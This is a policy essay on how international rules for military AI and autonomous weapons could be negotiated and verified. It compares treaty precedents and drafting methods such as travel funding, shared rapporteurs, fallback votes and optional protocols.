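Researchers have proposed ways to check AI. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recommends that states first agree on what to share, such as code, training data and logs, and that they monitor the computing power used for military AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours whistleblower programmes and interviews, which have strong precedents. It also proposes keeping a model inside a secure, closely watched data centre, which could work for a large planning system but would do little about a small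 program already installed on thousands of drones.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for military AI. Nearly every state has joined it, but it has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes its violation as notorious. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for about two decades. So a government can take full part in drafting a treaty and still violate it when no one can check compliance.

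Weak inspection therefore makes inclusion less valuable for compliance, though it should affect signatures less. It also makes compliance depend more on legitimacy. If Franck and Tyler are right, legitimacy should matter most where punishment is unlikely. But no study has measured its effect on armies, and the Soviet case shows that it can be far too weak to secure compliance.

### Civilian products and private suppliers

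Chemical plants, like AI, have both civilian and military uses, and the chemical weapons negotiators dealt with this by providing for factory inspections and promising members easier trade. Civilian and military uses overlap more in AI. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* mentions the targeting software Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza, and the commercial model Claude, which the United States used in Iran. A rule broad enough to cover Claude would reach a product that offices use every day, so governments will want narrow definitions.

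Poorer states have more reason to attend talks on military AI because it overlaps with civilian technology that they want and can bargain for. The Australia Group's 1992 promise on exports shows that such a bargain can win support for a strict text. Without similar terms, many of these states would have reason to see limits on military AI as another export control.

Firms hold much of the knowledge, too. The armies that opposed strict rules in 1974 knew what their own weapons could do, but a government that buys targeting software today may know only what the seller has told it. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), an article about AI-enabled weapons in Africa, warns that rules will fail if buyers cannot test suppliers' claims. A seat at the talks is therefore less useful to a delegate without independent engineers, who cannot judge whether a proposed limit is feasible and may rely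 on large states that have such engineers. Fazal's worry about leaving soldiers out of the drafting applies equally to the people who write the software. REAIM has at least brought companies into its summits.

### Non-aligned states that use the weapons

Many of the African governments that united behind the landmine ban in 1997 were thinking of mines in their own fields. Fewer non-aligned states can now regard AI weapons as only other countries' weapons. India is developing military AI. Iran builds attack drones and has supplied them to Russia, and Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso have bought armed Turkish drones to use against rebels. The Turkish drones need a human pilot on the ground, but buyers will probably want more autonomy as jamming cuts the radio link. According to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), states that want a treaty say that armies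 are already using AI-powered weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East.

This moves military AI closer to Protocol II than to the mine ban. A government that fights rebels with drones has the same reason to want an exemption as the governments that cut down Protocol II in 1977. Broad participation should therefore produce weaker text on internal conflict and policing than on wars between states. The change is only partial, because most members of the movement have no such weapons and have voted for the UN resolutions on the subject.

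### Six ways to draft, compared

The table gives the likely effect of each method on who attends, who controls the text and how strict it is.

| Method | Attendance | Control of the text | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for delegates and experts | Higher, up to a point | Somewhat wider, if the same people keep coming | Little direct effect |
| Hold regional consultations before a draft exists | Brings in ministries that cannot travel to Geneva | Wider if a vote follows, otherwise the host keeps it | Follows the region's interests |
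| Share or rotate drafting posts | No change | Much wider | Small effect while any state can veto |
| Seek consensus, then vote | Strong states may leave | Moves to the majority | Rises or falls with the majority's wishes |
| Broad framework, optional protocols | Widest | Each group writes its own protocol | Low in the framework, high in the protocols |
| Like-minded drafting outside the CCW | Loses some great powers, can admit states outside the CCW | Supporters hold it | Highest, for those that join |

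### Money and regional meetings

Travel grants are the easiest of these to arrange, and the CCW already has some. *Which countries send more delegates to climate change conferences* found that money enlarges delegations only up to a point, and that distance from the venue discourages attendance. Elsig and Milewicz add that a poor country may send someone from a local embassy who is less skilled than a diplomat from the capital. Sessions that run late also cause problems. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* describes one that overran by more than 30 hours, and many small delegations had to leave before the remaining governments took the final decisions. The CCW's review conference ran a similar risk when it settled its mandate between 2:00 and 5:00 on a Saturday morning.

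A fund that sends two new people to each session adds seats but not influence. Klöck and Castro (2022) studied how small delegations make up for their size, such as by relying on experienced negotiators. Paying for one army lawyer and one engineer to attend for five years would probably do more than paying for a large delegation. Because attachment to a text seems to end at signature, some of the money should also go to officials from the ministries that will later handle ratification. Preparatory meetings could take place online, as Bayer and colleagues suggest, provided that the inconvenient meeting times rotate between continents.

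Regional consultations cost governments less, but organisers can hear proposals and still write the text they had already planned. The REAIM record is consistent with this problem. Despite a second round of meetings, endorsements fell from 61 in Seoul to 35 at the close of the A Coruña summit, and late signatures raised the total only to 45. The African landmine meetings of 1997 worked better because the governments there were preparing for a conference in which they would have votes, while those at the REAIM consultations were advising a host that would draft the text itself. Organisers could give consulted governments more influence by circulating the draft months ahead and answering each region's proposals in writing.

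A region can also make useful progress outside the Geneva talks. The Future Society suggests that African governments use their buying power and regional checks to test suppliers' claims and penalise false ones. A dozen ministries with the same contract terms would have more leverage than one. Kenya is an obvious candidate to convene them because it hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

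### The drafting posts and the vote

The American rapporteurs of 1974-75 showed how much a drafter can do in an open committee. The British delegation at the same session reported home that no text with Britain's name on it would ever win the acceptance that one with African or Asian sponsors could. Sharing the drafting posts may therefore help a text win support even where it changes little of the wording.

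There are good reasons to doubt that the posts matter much in the CCW. Peru's Schialer wrote the draft mandate in October 2026, but Russia and the United States had removed its substance within a week of negotiation. Rotation also has a drawback, because a drafter needs time to learn who will accept what. Baxter and Aldrich were both experienced lawyers, and Aldrich had watched the committee at work for a session before he took over.

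Both difficulties are reasons to share the post instead of rotating it. Two rapporteurs from different regions would have to agree on each report, and could list the proposals they had rejected and why. They would also find it harder to close a discussion early. Before the 2026 sessions, In den Bosch was urging delegations not to suggest new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will. With nine months left that was reasonable, but it favoured whoever had already put ideas forward. A shared post cannot overcome a veto, so it would be most useful in a forum that can vote.

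The fallback vote has the best support in the record. It produced Protocol I and the Arms Trade Treaty, and in Oslo in 1997 it was enough for delegations to know that a vote was possible. But Elsig and Milewicz point out that under consensus, delegations are less likely to ignore a diplomat who can block a text, which encourages every delegation to propose wording. A conference that seeks agreement first and votes only after a fixed date keeps much of that benefit.

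Washington and Moscow would presumably reply that they would not take part in a conference that could outvote them. They can also prevent the CCW from becoming such a conference, since changing its consensus practice would itself need consensus. Russia has used its power to block consensus over smaller matters. Stop Killer Robots complained that Russia's dispute over the rules of procedure also kept the public from watching the substantive discussions at one annual meeting, because the livestream stopped before they began.

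A voting conference would therefore have to come from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. If the great powers stayed away, the conference would lose their expertise and some of its prestige. It would lose little in legal obligation, because states don't have to ratify a treaty adopted by consensus either. A more serious worry is that the majority might vote to cut the limits on autonomous weapons used against rebels. In 1977 the two-thirds rule similarly helped to remove from Protocol II the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

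### Frameworks and breakaway treaties

A broad framework with optional protocols lets states accept different duties, as in Gilligan's model. Bernauer and colleagues give the climate treaties as an example. The framework convention mainly requires reporting and review, while the Kyoto Protocol sets precise targets for one group of countries. For military AI, the framework could require legal reviews of new systems, reports on serious accidents and help for states that lack engineers. Separate protocols could then ban weapons that target people, or require that an operator can always call off an attack.

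Governments may join the framework and ignore its protocols. The CCW has this structure and has gained no protocol since 2003, but that is because any member can veto a protocol, even one it does not want to join. If any group of members could adopt a protocol for itself, the stricter states would not have to wait for the others.

Enemies in a war might then have unequal duties, and if Morrow's findings hold here, a protocol that binds only one side would probably be weaker in practice. Its drafters could limit it to wars between its members, though civilians in other wars would then be protected only by the general rules. That seems acceptable as a first step. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that "ban or bust" debate may hide points on which states already agree, and a framework would let states write those points down.

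Like-minded drafting outside the CCW would move fastest, and the possible core group is growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots (2025)), and by August 2026 over 70 had. About fifty states attended Canada's first Ottawa meeting in 1996. But UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, had already called an outside process likely after the CCW's previous review conference in 2021, and five years later the same governments were still negotiating in Geneva.

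Their hesitation is understandable, since such a treaty would leave out the states with the most advanced weapons. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI, notes that the American national security strategy of 2025 promises dominance in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon followed it in January 2026 with a plan to speed up its use of AI. The landmine treaty restrained the United States for years without binding it, partly because the victims of mines were visible. Outsiders would find it harder to shame a government over software they cannot examine.

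Supporters reply that the veto in Geneva has kept the great powers in the talks without securing any binding limit from them, so a treaty that omits them would give up little. They also argue that an outside conference could be more inclusive for non-aligned states than the CCW, because those that are not parties to the CCW could propose amendments and vote instead of only observing. A treaty among seventy or more governments, many of them buyers, would also affect what manufacturers can sell, even if the manufacturers' home states refused to join.

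The strongest sequence in the older record is that of the Arms Trade Treaty, whose sponsors tried consensus and then took the text to a vote. For autonomous weapons, the expert group's two-year mandate provides a natural deadline. If the group recommends a non-binding framework in 2028, or cannot agree, the supporters could take their own draft to the General Assembly. They would have to start the regional meetings and appoint the drafters well before then, while the talks in Geneva continue.
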